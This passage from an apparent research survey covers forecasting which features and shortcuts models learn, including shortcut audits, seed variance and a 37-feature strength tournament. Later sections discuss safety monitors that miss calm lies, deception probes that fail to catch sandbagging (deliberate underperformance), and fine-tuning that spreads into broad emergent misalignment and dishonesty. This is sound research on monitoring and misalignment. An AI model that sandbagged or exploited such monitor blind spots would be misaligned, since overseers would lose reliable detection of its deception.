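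They then devised a measure that needs only the data. For each class and frequency, it counts the other classes that have less energy at that frequency on average, and subtracts the number that have more. Among ten ImageNet classes, zebras had unusually high energy at middle and high frequencies, and hummingbirds had unusually low energy at almost all frequencies. A ResNet-18 learned these two classes faster than the others.

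The researchers needed the trained network to find the shortcuts themselves. They removed one frequency at a time, recorded how much the loss rose, and kept the 5% of frequencies that mattered most for each class. They identified a shortcut if the network still recognized the class from those frequencies alone and also mistook many other pictures for it. Zebras and container ships met both conditions. The network recognized 80% of zebras and mistook 12% of other pictures for them, and for container ships the figures were 54% and 19%. Hummingbirds did not qualify because the network mistook only 2% of other pictures for them.

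If the data measure had been used to forecast shortcuts, it would have correctly flagged zebras, wrongly flagged hummingbirds and missed container ships. Two classes picked at random from the ten would include at least one of the two with shortcuts 38% of the time, so this result is little evidence that the measure can predict shortcuts. It was better at its intended purpose of showing which classes the network would learn early. The shortcuts also varied between networks. A larger ResNet-50 also had a shortcut for container ships, but its other one was for airliners instead of zebras.

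### A feature nobody has named

The laboratory studies all measure availability starting from a list of features that someone has already chosen. If the true shortcut is missing from the list, even a perfect ranking method will rank the wrong feature first. More compute or a better theory of learning speed does not solve this problem.

Most methods for extending the list start from a trained model. *SPELUNKA* (2026) notes that earlier work looks for groups of examples on which a model performs badly, which requires a model and a clear measure of failure. *"World Knowledge" in the Weights* (2026) automates the search by tracing which internal features a trained vision transformer connects to a class and flagging those that rarely appear with the class in broader collections of images. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating data bias and ensuring reliable evaluation of AI models*,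 use models with different inductive biases to identify the shortcuts in a dataset. Training these models could serve as pilot runs, but the method does not forecast shortcuts from the data alone.

A forecaster could still start with a list of shortcuts found in older models, though it won't include a shortcut peculiar to a new dataset. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) assembled 124 confirmed misleading patterns and tested 15 models that answer questions about pictures. Even the best models often relied on the patterns.

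### Searching the data before training

Tools that search the data itself for shortcuts are older than the current language models. *ShortcutLens* (2022) extracted possible shortcuts from language benchmarks and displayed them for the datasets' creators to inspect. Language models can now do much of the inspection. In *Shortcut Learning in Legal Judgment Prediction* (2026), an audit of 5,000 three-word phrases from UK employment tribunal cases flagged 200, such as "sought to amend", that might give away the outcome.

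Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, go further and check whether trained models use the patterns that the search finds. Their method has three steps:

1. A language model reads training examples without their labels and proposes surface patterns. It writes each one as a line of code that returns true or false for any example.
2. The code runs on a sample of 5,000 examples. Statistical tests keep the patterns that go with a particular label in two separate parts of the sample, and the ten best go forward.
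3. Once a classifier has been trained, a language model rewrites examples to remove a pattern while preserving the meaning. If the classifier's probability for the associated label drops, the classifier was using the pattern.

The first two steps need no trained classifier, so they could produce a list of candidates before training. The third step scores that list. Ravuru and Srivastava tried the procedure on two early language models, BERT and its more heavily pretrained successor RoBERTa. One of the datasets was MNLI, in which the task is to say whether the first sentence of a pair implies the second, contradicts it or does neither.

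| Dataset | Patterns tested | Used by BERT | Used by RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI (sentence pairs) | 10 | 9 | 6 |
| CivilComments (toxic online comments) | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| SST-2 (positive or negative reviews) | 5 | 0 | not tested |
| IMDB (positive or negative reviews) | 8 | 0 | not tested |

If each pattern on the list counts as a forecast that BERT will use it, 19 of the 33 forecasts were correct. The success rate ranged from 0% to 100% across datasets, and the strength of the statistical link did not explain the difference. One MNLI pattern, "always" or "every" in the first sentence with "never" or "no" in the second, multiplied the odds of a contradiction by ten, yet neither model used it. The reviews' patterns were also strongly linked to their labels, but the success rate there was zero. Ravuru and Srivastava expected this, because words of praise and complaint are what the task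 is about. The count for CivilComments may be slightly too high, because the edits removed several patterns together. When the edits removed one pattern at a time, BERT used nine.

It is harder to say how many shortcuts the search missed. CivilComments allows a partial check because it comes with labels for eight identity groups that a classifier might wrongly associate with toxicity. The search found six of them and missed "male" and "female". A simpler search for the single words most associated with a label found none of the eight, because its top ten words were all insults.

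These results probably overstate how well the method would find new shortcuts. Papers from 2018 and 2019 had already described the main MNLI shortcuts, such as negation and shared words, and the language model that proposed the patterns was very likely trained on those papers or discussions of them. The method also misses any shortcut that can't be written as a line of code, such as topic or writing style.

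Ravuru and Srivastava also searched RewardBench2, a set of preferred and rejected answers for testing reward models, which score a language model's outputs. In the safety portion, apologetic refusals almost perfectly predicted which answer was preferred. In some other portions, length and formatting predicted it. They didn't check whether any reward model uses these patterns, so the patterns are only possible shortcuts. In the portion on following precise instructions, none of the 95 candidates passed the statistical tests. That could mean there is no shortcut, or that the code couldn't express it.

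Possible shortcuts can also be identified before training by finding inputs that vary when the correct answer doesn't. Tanaka and colleagues studied models that predict which of several search algorithms will do best on a numerical problem. Some of these algorithms use only the order of the values they find, so stretching the scale of values without changing their order doesn't affect them. Any input to the predictor that does change under stretching is therefore a possible shortcut. The trained predictor did rely on such inputs, as its R² (the share of variation it explains) fell from 0.85 on ordinary test problems to 0.23 on stretched ones. A predictor restricted to inputs that stretching doesn't change scored 0.45 on both.

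This covers a whole class of shortcuts without anyone having to name each one. But it requires knowing exactly which changes are irrelevant. We can derive these mathematically for search algorithms, but for photographs of birds, somebody has to think of changes such as swapping the background.

### The same data and a different seed

Even if the list is complete and the ranking method is good, the random seed can still decide the outcome. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, trained 100 copies of BERT on MNLI. They all started from the same pretrained weights and differed only in the starting weights of a small classifier on top and the order of the training examples. On new MNLI pairs, every copy scored between 83.6% and 84.8%.

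The researchers then tested the copies on HANS, a set of sentence pairs designed to expose shortcuts. One shortcut is to answer that the first sentence implies the second whenever the first contains all the words in the second. This gives the wrong answer for "The doctor visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctor". On such pairs, the copies' accuracy ranged from 0% to 66%. Nothing in their scores on ordinary examples had indicated such a spread.

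But the seed made little difference when the first sentence was passive. On pairs such as "The senators were helped by the managers" followed by "The senators helped the managers", every copy scored between 0% and 4%. A forecaster could have been confident about the passive sentences and uncertain about the others, even though the model, data and shortcut were the same. Later work, described in *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), found that the copies fall into two groups, one using syntax and the other mostly ignoring word order. The groups lie in separate low-loss regions of the space of possible weights.

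D'Amour and colleagues found similar variation in image classifiers. They trained 50 ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet that differed only in the seed. The standard deviation of accuracy across the networks was about 0.1 percentage points on ordinary pictures and 2.4 points on heavily pixelated ones. A network's accuracy on ordinary pictures was a weak predictor of how it would handle corrupted ones. They also pretrained five copies of a larger BERT and fine-tuned each one 20 times. Reliance on gender stereotypes varied with both the pretraining seed and the fine-tuning seed, so fixing the pretrained model removes only some of the uncertainty.

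Part of the spread between runs comes from the test set, because a finite set of questions suits some networks better than others by chance. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) separated this effect from real differences between networks by fine-tuning two sizes of BERT 1,000 times each. For the smaller model, the standard deviation of the error rate was 0.80 points, but the estimated standard deviation from real differences was only 0.21. For the larger model, the figures were 2.24 and 2.08, so almost all of the spread was real, and single runs were harder to forecast than with the smaller model.

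### When the data make the outcome predictable

These studies show that seeds matter, but they don't show when. In *Sometimes I am a Tree*, Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024) found conditions under which seeds matter most. The researchers trained small transformers to turn statements into questions. Given "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait", a network can follow the shortcut and move the first auxiliary verb to the front, or follow the rule of English and move the main clause's auxiliary. Both give "Does my unicorn move the dogs that do wait?" The conflict test uses statements such as "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", where the shortcut produces "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?"

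All the question examples in training fitted both rules. The networks also had to copy other statements word for word, and the researchers varied these statements. Some had a clause between the subject and its verb, which makes sentence structure hard to ignore. None of the 50 seeds learned the English rule when no copied statements had such a clause, but most did when all of them had one. With a mixture, some runs ended at 0% on the conflict test and others at 100%, while many swung back and forth during training. The variety of sentence structures had a similar effect. The networks memorized the structures when there were fewer than five, were unstable with between about 5 and 20, and reliably settled on a general rule with 50 or more.

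A forecaster could check both properties before training. In this task, one-sided and varied data justify a fairly confident forecast, while mixed data justify only a probability for each outcome. However, the sentences came from a small artificial grammar, and nobody has shown where the unstable range lies for ordinary text.

Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, connect this variation to abilities that seem to appear suddenly as models grow. They trained 200 small transformers of each size to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes the runs formed two clusters, one that could do the longer sums and one that could not. As the networks grew, the share of successful runs rose gradually, but the most common result jumped from failure to success. Someone who trained one network of each size would see the ability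 appear suddenly, at a size that depended partly on chance.

The same pattern appeared in a pretrained language model with half a billion parameters. The researchers made 80 copies, reset the last attention layer and the output layer differently in each, and trained them further on a mix of news articles and multiple-choice questions. When questions made up 5% of the mix, most copies failed to answer in the right format. At 10%, the copies split into two groups, and above 20%, all of them scored around or above chance. The split also appeared in the loss, so it was not caused by scoring answers as simply right or wrong.

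### Forecasting odds

If the seed can change the solution, a forecast should give a probability for each solution. When 70% of seeds lead to the intended rule and 30% to the shortcut, a forecaster who doesn't know how each seed will turn out can be right at most 70% of the time, by always naming the intended rule. The same accuracy would be mediocre in a training setup where every seed led to the same solution.

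A forecast gets the best expected Brier score, which is the lowest, when its probability matches how often the outcome occurs. If 70% of runs learn the intended rule, giving that rule a probability of 1 scores 0.30 on average, 0.5 scores 0.25, and 0.7 scores 0.21. Seed noise matters most when two solutions are nearly tied, as with some pairs of text features in language models. It also shifts the training step at which a reward hack emerges.

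In this example, a single pilot run would indicate the shortcut 30% of the time. Ten runs would estimate the 70% with a standard error of about 14 percentage points, and 80 runs, as in Zhao and colleagues' experiments, would reduce that to about 5 points. Rare shortcuts are harder to detect. If a shortcut appears in 5% of runs, there is a 60% chance that it will appear in none of ten pilot runs, and it takes 59 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

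Training a very large model 59 times is too expensive. Zhao and colleagues' results suggest estimating the odds of learning a given solution on small models and extrapolating, since those odds often change smoothly with size. But this fails if the small models are all too small to learn the solution. Single-layer transformers never solved the longer sums, however wide they were, so no number of runs at that depth would have shown that deeper transformers could.

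Averages can mislead in the same way. When Zhao and colleagues repeated the question-forming task with three-layer networks, most networks scored around 70% on the conflict test because they applied neither rule consistently. With six layers, most scored 100% and some scored 0%. Extrapolating from the three-layer average would have led a forecaster to expect larger networks to be usually right, and to miss the minority that followed the shortcut every time.

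## Pretrained language models: rating text features against each other

Most of the networks described so far started from random parameters and had to build every feature they used. A language model trained on billions of words already represents grammar, topic, tone and much else before it is fine-tuned (trained further on a narrower task). Fine-tuning can then work largely by changing how much the model relies on features it already has. In the terms of the bit-counting theories, pretraining reduces the number of bits each feature requires, and does so more for some features than for others. *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (2026) accordingly treats a shortcut learned in fine-tuning as new reliance on something the pretrained model already represents.

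This should help a forecaster, because anyone with the model's weights can measure the representations before fine-tuning starts. But a feature's presence in the model is not enough to predict its use. A simple classifier can recover who did what to whom from BERT's internal activity with over 90% accuracy, yet fine-tuned copies of BERT often failed to use that information on the HANS sentence pairs.

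### Extractability and evidence

In *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, Charles Lovering and three colleagues (2021) proposed that two quantities explain such cases. One is extractability, how easily a classifier starting from the pretrained model can learn to detect a feature. They measured it by prequential coding, in which fewer bits mean higher extractability. The other is evidence, the share of fine-tuning examples in which the shortcut appears without the intended feature and the label follows the intended feature.

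One task was to tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. "No student who was wrong ever resigned" is grammatical because "no" governs "ever". "The student who was not wrong ever resigned" is ungrammatical, although it also contains a negation word. A model that only looks for negation words gets the first sentence right and the second one wrong, so the second counts as evidence against the shortcut.

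The first experiment used a small network trained from scratch on lists of ten numbers, where the shortcut was always the presence of the number 2. When the intended feature was the presence of the number 1, it was about as extractable as the shortcut, and the network learned it once 0.1% of the examples counted against the shortcut. In another task, the intended feature was that the first and last numbers matched. Extracting it took about a thousand times as many bits as extracting the shortcut, and the network failed to learn it even when a large share of the examples counted against the shortcut.

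The researchers then fine-tuned several pretrained models on 20 pairs of features in English sentences. For each pair, they recorded the smallest share of evidence against the shortcut at which the model became almost perfect. The more extractable the intended feature was relative to the shortcut, the less evidence the model needed. The rank correlation was −0.82 for BERT, −0.74 for RoBERTa, −0.67 for T5, and −0.50 for GPT-2. When the intended feature was easier to extract than the shortcut, models learned it without any evidence against the shortcut. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (Cruz, Pona and colleagues, 2023) reports a similar relationship for GPT-2 trained by reinforcement learning.

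These correlations are strong for a measure taken before the two features compete, but they show only how well it ranks the pairs, not how well it predicts the amount of evidence each pair needs. For RoBERTa, the shortcut's code length alone had a correlation of −0.73, so the intended feature's extractability added almost nothing. The researchers also updated all of the model's parameters while measuring extractability, so each measurement is a series of small fine-tuning runs. They note that they have not shown that extractability causes a model to use a feature.

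The same measure did fairly well on question answering. Shinoda, Sugawara and Aizawa (2022), in *Which Shortcut Solution Do Question Answering Models Prefer to Learn?*, fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa on questions that several shortcuts could all answer, such as taking the answer from the first sentence or from the sentence most similar to the question. In seven of eight comparisons, the model preferred the shortcut with the shortest code. The exception was on one dataset, where RoBERTa preferred using the first sentence (4,220 bits) to matching words (3,730 bits).

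Shinoda and colleagues also found that easier shortcuts needed a smaller share of counterexamples, which seems to contradict the earlier result. But they used a different criterion, the share at which a model scored equally well on questions where the shortcut works and questions where it doesn't. The second kind may be harder, so a gap in scores doesn't by itself show that the model is using the shortcut.

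### Represented early, preferred late

Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Which Features Matter*, measured how much pretraining a model needs before it prefers grammatical features to surface ones. They pretrained versions of RoBERTa on 1 million to 1 billion words and compared them with the published model, which was pretrained on about 30 billion. They then fine-tuned each version on 20 tasks, each pairing one of four grammatical features with one of five surface features. In one task, every positive sentence had a main verb ending in "-ing" and contained the word "the", while the negative sentences had neither. The conflict test used sentences with only one of the two features.

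The researchers first checked that the models could learn each feature when it was the only one that fitted the labels. Most could, even after little pretraining, although two of the grammatical features required at least 100 million words of it. When both features fitted the labels, every version pretrained on up to 1 billion words generally followed the surface feature. Only the published model regularly followed the grammatical one, though it often followed the surface feature instead.

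They also replaced up to 1% of the training examples with ones on which the two features disagreed and the label followed grammar. Models with more pretraining needed fewer of these examples to switch:

| Words of pretraining | Share of conflicting examples at which grammar overtook the surface feature |
|---|---|
| 1 million | Not reached at 1% |
| 10 million or 100 million | Between 0.3% and 1% |
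| 1 billion | Between 0.1% and 0.3% |
| About 30 billion | Already divided between the two at 0% |

A model can therefore represent a feature long before it prefers that feature. The extractability account could still be right, because code length can keep falling after accuracy stops rising. But Warstadt and colleagues did not measure code lengths. They also chose model sizes separately for each amount of data, so the amount of data may not explain the whole shift.

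The results varied widely between pairs of features. Models rarely relied on sentence length over grammar, even with little pretraining, but they often relied on title-case capitalization over grammar. A general rule such as "well-trained models prefer grammar" would have been wrong for many pairs, so a forecaster needs a way to compare individual features.

### A tournament of 37 features

The feature-strength study from Redwood Research (2026) rates each feature. Every contest follows the same design as the one between Spanish code and English prose. Two features with two values each make four kinds of passage. The classifier trains on two of these, in which each value of one feature always appears with the same value of the other, and the conflict test uses the remaining two.

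| | Code | Prose |
|---|---|---|
| **Spanish** | Training, labelled X | Conflict test |
| **English** | Conflict test | Training, labelled Y |

If the trained classifier labels Spanish prose X and English code Y, it is sorting by language. If it gives the opposite labels, it is sorting by whether the passage is code.

The researchers chose 37 features. Some were stylistic, such as formality, hedging and the use of "I". Others concerned structure or content, such as telling a story, giving harmful advice or stating falsehoods. The rest were mechanical, including all capitals, a planted nonsense word, and leetspeak, which replaces letters with similar-looking digits. These features make 666 pairs, and the researchers could build all four kinds of passage for 663 of them. They trained on each of those pairs in both directions (Spanish code against English prose, then Spanish prose against English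 code), which gave 1,326 contests.

One language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, wrote most of the passages, and another, Claude Sonnet 4.6, checked that each had the right features. Both classes covered the same topics, so topic could not predict the label. For each contest, the researchers fine-tuned all the weights of Qwen3-1.7B, a small open-weight language model. They also trained probes, linear classifiers that take the model's internal activity as input and leave its weights unchanged. The main probe used the activity averaged over the whole passage.

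To score a contest, they converted the classifier's probabilities to log-odds and averaged them over the two kinds of test passage. Suppose the classifier gives Spanish prose a 95% probability of X and English code a 90% probability of Y. The log-odds in favour of language are ln(0.95/0.05) = 2.9 and ln(0.90/0.10) = 2.2, so language wins with an average of about 2.6. The unit is the nat, and each additional nat multiplies the odds by about 2.7.

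The researchers found that a single number for each feature was enough to predict most of these margins:

margin of A over B = strength of A − strength of B

If language had a strength of 9, code 4 and lying 1, language would beat code by 5 nats and lying by 8, and code would beat lying by 3. As with Elo ratings in chess, only the differences matter, because adding the same amount to every strength doesn't change any prediction. The researchers chose the strengths that gave the smallest total squared error across the measured margins.

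To test the rule, they left out one pair at a time, refitted the strengths to the remaining pairs, and predicted the missing result.

| | Fine-tuned model | Probe |
|---|---|---|
| Winner predicted correctly | 92.4% | 96.5% |
| Variation in margins explained (R²) | 0.74 | 0.85 |
| If A beats B and B beats C, A also beats C | 98.4% | 99.7% |

Simpler predictors were much less accurate. Passage length predicted 53% of the winners, and topic and paragraph layout did no better than guessing. The words in the passages predicted about 67%, which the researchers attribute to features such as language and code, whose two values have very different vocabularies.

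### Why a probe follows the larger difference

For the probe, a short calculation shows why ratings work. Suppose the average activity for a passage is a baseline, m, plus or minus one vector for each feature. Let a be the vector for language and b the vector for code:

- Spanish code: m + a + b
- English prose: m − a − b
- Spanish prose: m + a − b
- English code: m − a + b

The training procedure penalizes large weights, and under a strong penalty a probe points roughly from the average of one training class to the average of the other. That direction is a + b, and the boundary passes through m. The probe's score for Spanish prose is therefore

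(a + b) · (a − b) = |a|² − |b|²

because the two cross terms, −a·b and b·a, cancel. A positive score puts Spanish prose in the same class as Spanish code. English code gets the same score with the opposite sign, so the probe sorts both kinds of passage by language if |a| is larger than |b|, and by code if it is smaller.

For example, let a = (3, 0) and b = (1, 2). The probe points along (4, 2), and Spanish prose differs from the baseline by (2, −2), which gives a score of 8 − 4 = 4. The squared lengths of a and b are 9 and 5, which also differ by 4. So a feature's strength for a probe is the squared distance by which the feature moves the model's average activity. The same square appeared in the linear model of learning speed.

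The calculation assumes that features add together and that activity varies equally in every direction. Neither assumption is exactly true, but the measured strengths for probes still closely followed the measured differences in activity, including for odd features such as leetspeak and the planted nonsense word.

The fit was much worse for fine-tuning, where many of the planted marks were far stronger than their effect on average activity suggested. A mark that appears once hardly changes an average over a whole passage, but a fine-tuned model can learn to attend to it. When the researchers instead measured activity at the prompt's last position, just before the model answers, the rank correlation between the difference in activity and fine-tuning strength rose from 0.63 to 0.85.

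### Prediction by interpolation

The 92.4% accuracy is for predicting the result of one contest between features from the results of others. To predict language against code, the researchers used the other contests involving either feature, each of which required a finished training run and a conflict test. A feature that has never competed has no estimated strength, so someone who suspects a new shortcut needs to run at least one contest between it and a rated feature, which amounts to a pilot run.

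Ratings could still save a lot of training. In principle, 36 well-chosen contests would be enough to estimate the strengths of all 37 features and predict the results for the other 627 pairs. These predictions would be less accurate than the published ones because each strength would be based on far fewer results, but the researchers don't report by how much.

The activity at the last position can be used to forecast winners without running any contests, because it comes from the model before fine-tuning. This still requires labelled passages of all four kinds, so that the other feature cancels out. The activity's correlation of 0.85 with the fitted strengths suggests it would predict many winners, but the study does not report how many.

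The ratings also carry over between models. On 100 pairs, the probes' ranking for Qwen3-1.7B had a rank correlation of 0.98 to 0.99 with the rankings for four other models, including one with 32 billion parameters and two from other developers. For fine-tuning, the correlations were between 0.82 and 0.92, with the lowest for the largest model. A developer could therefore rate features on a small model and use the ratings for a larger one, though they would be somewhat less accurate. It would be a mistake to apply the probes' ratings to fine-tuning, because the two sets of strengths had a rank correlation of only 0.63.

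In smaller tests, the ranking also held under other kinds of training. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers, produced the same winners as ordinary fine-tuning in contests with a clear favourite. A reward model trained on answers whose quality varied with their style tended to learn whichever feature had won as a label. The choice of training method may still matter. In *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*, Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025) compared ordinary fine-tuning, DPO and a related method on mathematics, instruction-following and questions about documents, and found that no method was the most robust in every case.

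The researchers rate the rigour of their evidence slightly below that of a mid-programme update from MATS, which trains AI safety researchers. A person designed the experiments and wrote them up, but AI systems did most of the work of running them, and nobody reviewed the code in detail. The researchers put the chance that their overall story is right at around 80%, and think it more likely than not that at least one conclusion is wrong. They worry most about the process that generated the passages, which they only spot-checked. A hidden flaw there could affect hundreds of contests, and leaving out one pair at a time would not reveal it.

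### Where the ratings fail

Ratings are least useful when two features have similar strengths. In about 40% of fine-tuning runs on such pairs, the model learned neither feature and gave the same label to nearly every passage. Retraining on the same data sometimes changed which feature the model learned, as changing the seed did for BERT. A forecaster could still identify these uncertain cases in advance by their small predicted margins.

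The ratings fail more seriously when the feature a model learns depends on the direction of the correlation. When the researchers trained the model to separate confident, happy passages from hedged, sad ones, it learned mood. When they trained it to separate confident, sad passages from hedged, happy ones, it learned confidence. Both tests used the same two features, so giving each feature a fixed strength cannot predict both results. Reversing the correlation also changed which feature the model learned when sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false claim) was paired with hedging or with the use of parentheses.

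The calculation implies that these reversals shouldn't happen in probes, because reversing the correlation changes b to −b, which has the same length. In practice, nearly all the reversals occurred in fine-tuned models. They were more common when the two features had related effects on the model's activity, but many related pairs showed no reversal. The researchers looked for a rule to predict the exceptions but did not find one.

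They also tested six features at once, each linked to its own class. The probes and fine-tuned models agreed less than they had with two features, by an amount that depended on which layer the probe read, so the two-feature ratings did not extend to this case in any simple way. This matters because real training data rarely contain exactly two candidate features. Shinoda and colleagues found that their question-answering models had learned a mixture of several shortcuts, which a forecast of only one shortcut would miss.

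### Lying near the bottom

Lying, harmfulness, sycophancy and references to being an AI were among the weakest of the 37 features. The ratings correctly predict that a classifier will usually learn a competing feature instead of one of these, but someone building a safety monitor would want it to learn these.

In one contest, the classifier trained on passages in which lying and emotional tone went together. The test passage was flat and factual-sounding, but every sentence in it was false, including a claim that underground clockwork engines cause the tides. The classifier favoured the label "not emotional" by 5.6 nats, or odds of about 270 to 1. A monitor trained to detect lies would probably miss calm ones if all the lies in its training data were emotional.

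With Qwen3.6-27B, a much larger model, harmfulness became a good deal stronger under fine-tuning, and the other features became slightly stronger. The probe results changed less.

Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, found a similar weakness in probes trained to detect deception. They trained a probe on role-playing scenarios and tested it on other kinds of deception, scoring it by the chance that it ranks a random deceptive answer above a random honest one (guessing would score 0.5). On sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms, this probe scored 0.606, while one trained on sandbagging examples scored 0.869. The model's activity therefore contained information that could identify sandbagging, but the first probe had relied on something else, apparently surface features of the role-playing data.

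Yoo and Skapars then restricted the probe to between 8 and 15 of the main directions in which the model's activity varied. When they chose these directions using some labelled sandbagging answers, a probe trained only on role-playing scored 0.832. That choice requires data from the new setting, which a forecaster wouldn't have. When they had a language model choose the directions by judging whether each looked like a general sign of deception, the score rose only to 0.662. The same method did much better on false reports about insider trading, raising the score from 0.706 to 0.881.

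### Changing the winner

Engineers who expect a model to favour the wrong feature can try to change this, most simply by naming the intended feature in the prompt. For example, the prompt might tell the model to classify passages only by how many specific figures they contain. In fine-tuning, this shifted the result towards the named feature in a large majority of cases, including most of those where the model had favoured the other feature. With the 27-billion-parameter model, it worked even when the named feature was lying. Naming a few of the strongest features, such as leetspeak, shifted the result away from them, perhaps because they had little room to gain.

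Naming a feature in the instruction barely affected the probe that averaged over the passage, even when the instruction came first. The instruction changed the model's answer but had little effect on how the model represented the text.

*Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations* (Si, Friedman and colleagues, 2023) had reported something similar without fine-tuning. The researchers put 16 labelled examples in GPT-3's prompt, such as positive film reviews and negative restaurant reviews with opposite labels, and tested whether the model sorted new reviews by sentiment or by subject. For a version trained to follow instructions, an instruction naming the less usual feature raised the share of answers that followed it from 30.5% to 54.7%, on average over several tasks. Replacing half of the examples with ones that contradicted the other feature had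 slightly less effect. Instructions did not help the original GPT-3, and neither method reliably overrode a strong preference in either version.

Making the losing feature more intense also helped it in fine-tuned models, but had little effect in probes. In fine-tuning, changes such as making every sentence a blatant lie or every phrase emotional moved the margin towards that feature by 3.7 nats on average and reversed 58% of the near-ties. Contests with a clear favourite had margins of 10 to 30 nats, so their winners stayed the same. Probe margins moved by only 0.22 nats on average, and just one of the 663 probe contests changed winner.

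Another option is to add counterexamples, such as a few passages of English code labelled as code. The researchers found that the number of counterexamples mattered, rather than their share of the data. The bit-counting theories give a reason to expect this, because a model that follows the shortcut needs extra bits to encode each counterexample but almost none for further examples on which the features agree. If this holds generally, engineers can plan for a fixed number of counterexamples instead of adding more each time the dataset grows. It would also mean that the percentages in the earlier studies apply only to datasets of similar size.

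The researchers also trained on three of the four kinds of passage. In the Spanish and English example, this means adding English code with the same label as Spanish code, and testing on Spanish prose. Sorting by language alone then no longer fits the training data. Adding the third kind of passage moved almost every contest by 10 to 20 nats towards the intended feature, and the classifier labelled the fourth kind correctly in 69% of cases.

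Three kinds of passage still don't settle the rule, which makes the remaining failures less surprising. A classifier that answers X for anything that is either Spanish or code fits all three, but it gets Spanish prose wrong. The failures became systematic when the shortcut was more than about 12.7 nats stronger than the intended feature, so the ratings partly predict when a third kind of passage won't be enough. Most of the failures involved safety-relevant features such as lying. When the shortcut was leetspeak, the additional passages made hardly any difference.

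## Narrow fine-tuning: predicting how a trained behaviour spreads

When developers fine-tune a language model to write answers instead of labels, they need to know where else the trained behaviour will appear. Suppose every training example answers a medical question with bad advice. The model could learn to give bad advice only about medicine or to be harmful in general, and both solutions fit the data equally well. Questions on other subjects, such as how to invest savings, are the conflict test.

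### A surprise from insecure code

In 2025, Jan Betley and others reported that models often learn the general solution. After they fine-tuned models to write code with security flaws, the models gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code, an effect now called emergent misalignment. Betley's team discovered it by accident, according to *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026). Other researchers have since produced it by fine-tuning models on bad medical advice, dangerous sports recommendations and risky financial tips. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), fine-tuning Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial data raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0% to 40.7%.

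Data that nobody meant to be harmful can have similar effects. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) cites a business-skills dataset that Anthropic used to train Claude Opus 4.7 and that was found, after release, to have made the model more dishonest. For *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026), Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues fine-tuned models on real answers to chemistry questions from an online forum. The most downvoted answers caused broad misalignment, and the most upvoted answers also caused it, but to a lesser extent.

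The size of the effect also depends on details that a forecaster could easily overlook. When Li and colleagues presented the same content as code instead of advice, the rate of misaligned answers fell by 52.5% on average. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a difference in answer length accounted for most of the apparent success of using a few good examples to cure a misaligned model. The outcome is also hard to measure consistently. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) notes that the measured rate changes substantially when the same answers are scored by a different judge or with a different threshold. Its benchmark therefore measures eight kinds of misaligned behaviour separately.

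### Why the general solution usually wins

Anna Soligo, Edward Turner and others compared the two solutions. Ordinary fine-tuning on bad advice produced the general one. To get the narrow one, they had to add a penalty for changing the model's answers on other subjects. A model can therefore learn the narrow solution, but the general solution fits the training data with a smaller change to the parameters. Small random changes to the parameters also damage the general solution's fit less.

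A small linear model, like the one used earlier for learning speed, shows why staying narrow can take a larger change. Suppose that

harmfulness of an answer = w₁ × advice feature + w₂ × medical feature

The advice feature is 1 for every request for advice. The medical feature is 0.5 for medical questions and 0 for all others. Fine-tuning requires a harmfulness of 1 on medical questions, so the weights on the two features must satisfy w₁ + 0.5w₂ = 1. Gradient descent from zero reaches w₁ = 0.8 and w₂ = 0.4, which gives a harmfulness of 0.8 when the model advises on any other subject. The narrow solution is w₁ = 0 and w₂ = 2. The size of the weights (the square root of the sum of their squares) is 2 for the narrow solution and 0.89 for the one that gradient descent finds.

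Other attempts to reach a narrower solution by ordinary means have mostly failed. Zhang and colleagues trained a model on risky financial advice with different learning-rate schedules. They found no run that behaved clearly better on other questions at the same or lower training loss.

This account explains a result that researchers already knew. Using it to forecast the result for a new dataset would require finding both solutions and comparing them, which takes at least two training runs. The feature-strength ratings can't replace those runs, because they rank harmfulness near the bottom even though it spreads easily as a behaviour.

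### How far the behaviour spreads

Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, looked for a formula linking a behaviour's rate in the trained subject to its rate in another. They fine-tuned five models of different sizes and designs to give unsafe advice or to flatter the user, and varied the amount of data, the learning rate and other settings. For most pairs of subjects, the results fell close to a single line once they had converted each rate to a z-score, the point on a standard normal curve that has that share of the curve below it. A rate of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1, and 16% about −1. The line is

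z(rate in the other subject) = α + β × z(rate in the trained subject)

Suppose α is −0.5 and β is 0.6. A model that gives unsafe answers to 50% of medical questions would give them to about 31% of questions on the other subject. If the medical rate were 90%, the forecast would be about 61%.

The line fitted well for 14 pairs of subjects, with an R² of at least 0.9 for each. For models left out of the fit, the median R² was still 0.94 for flattery, but only 0.67 for unsafe advice. OLMo-3-7B had a slope of 0.16 from extreme sports to medicine, while the other four models had slopes between 0.39 and 0.66.

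Mukherjee and colleagues tried to keep a behaviour narrow by limiting how much fine-tuning could change the model. They used two common methods, a penalty on large weights and low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which restricts the form of the update. Both reduced the spread mainly by making the model learn less of the behaviour, and neither changed the slope much. Restricting the update to the last three layers did lower the slope for unsafe advice. From medicine to do-it-yourself questions, for example, the slope was 0.37, compared with 0.63 when only the first three layers could change. For flattery, the choice of layers made almost no difference, and the behaviour spread to other subjects at nearly its full rate.

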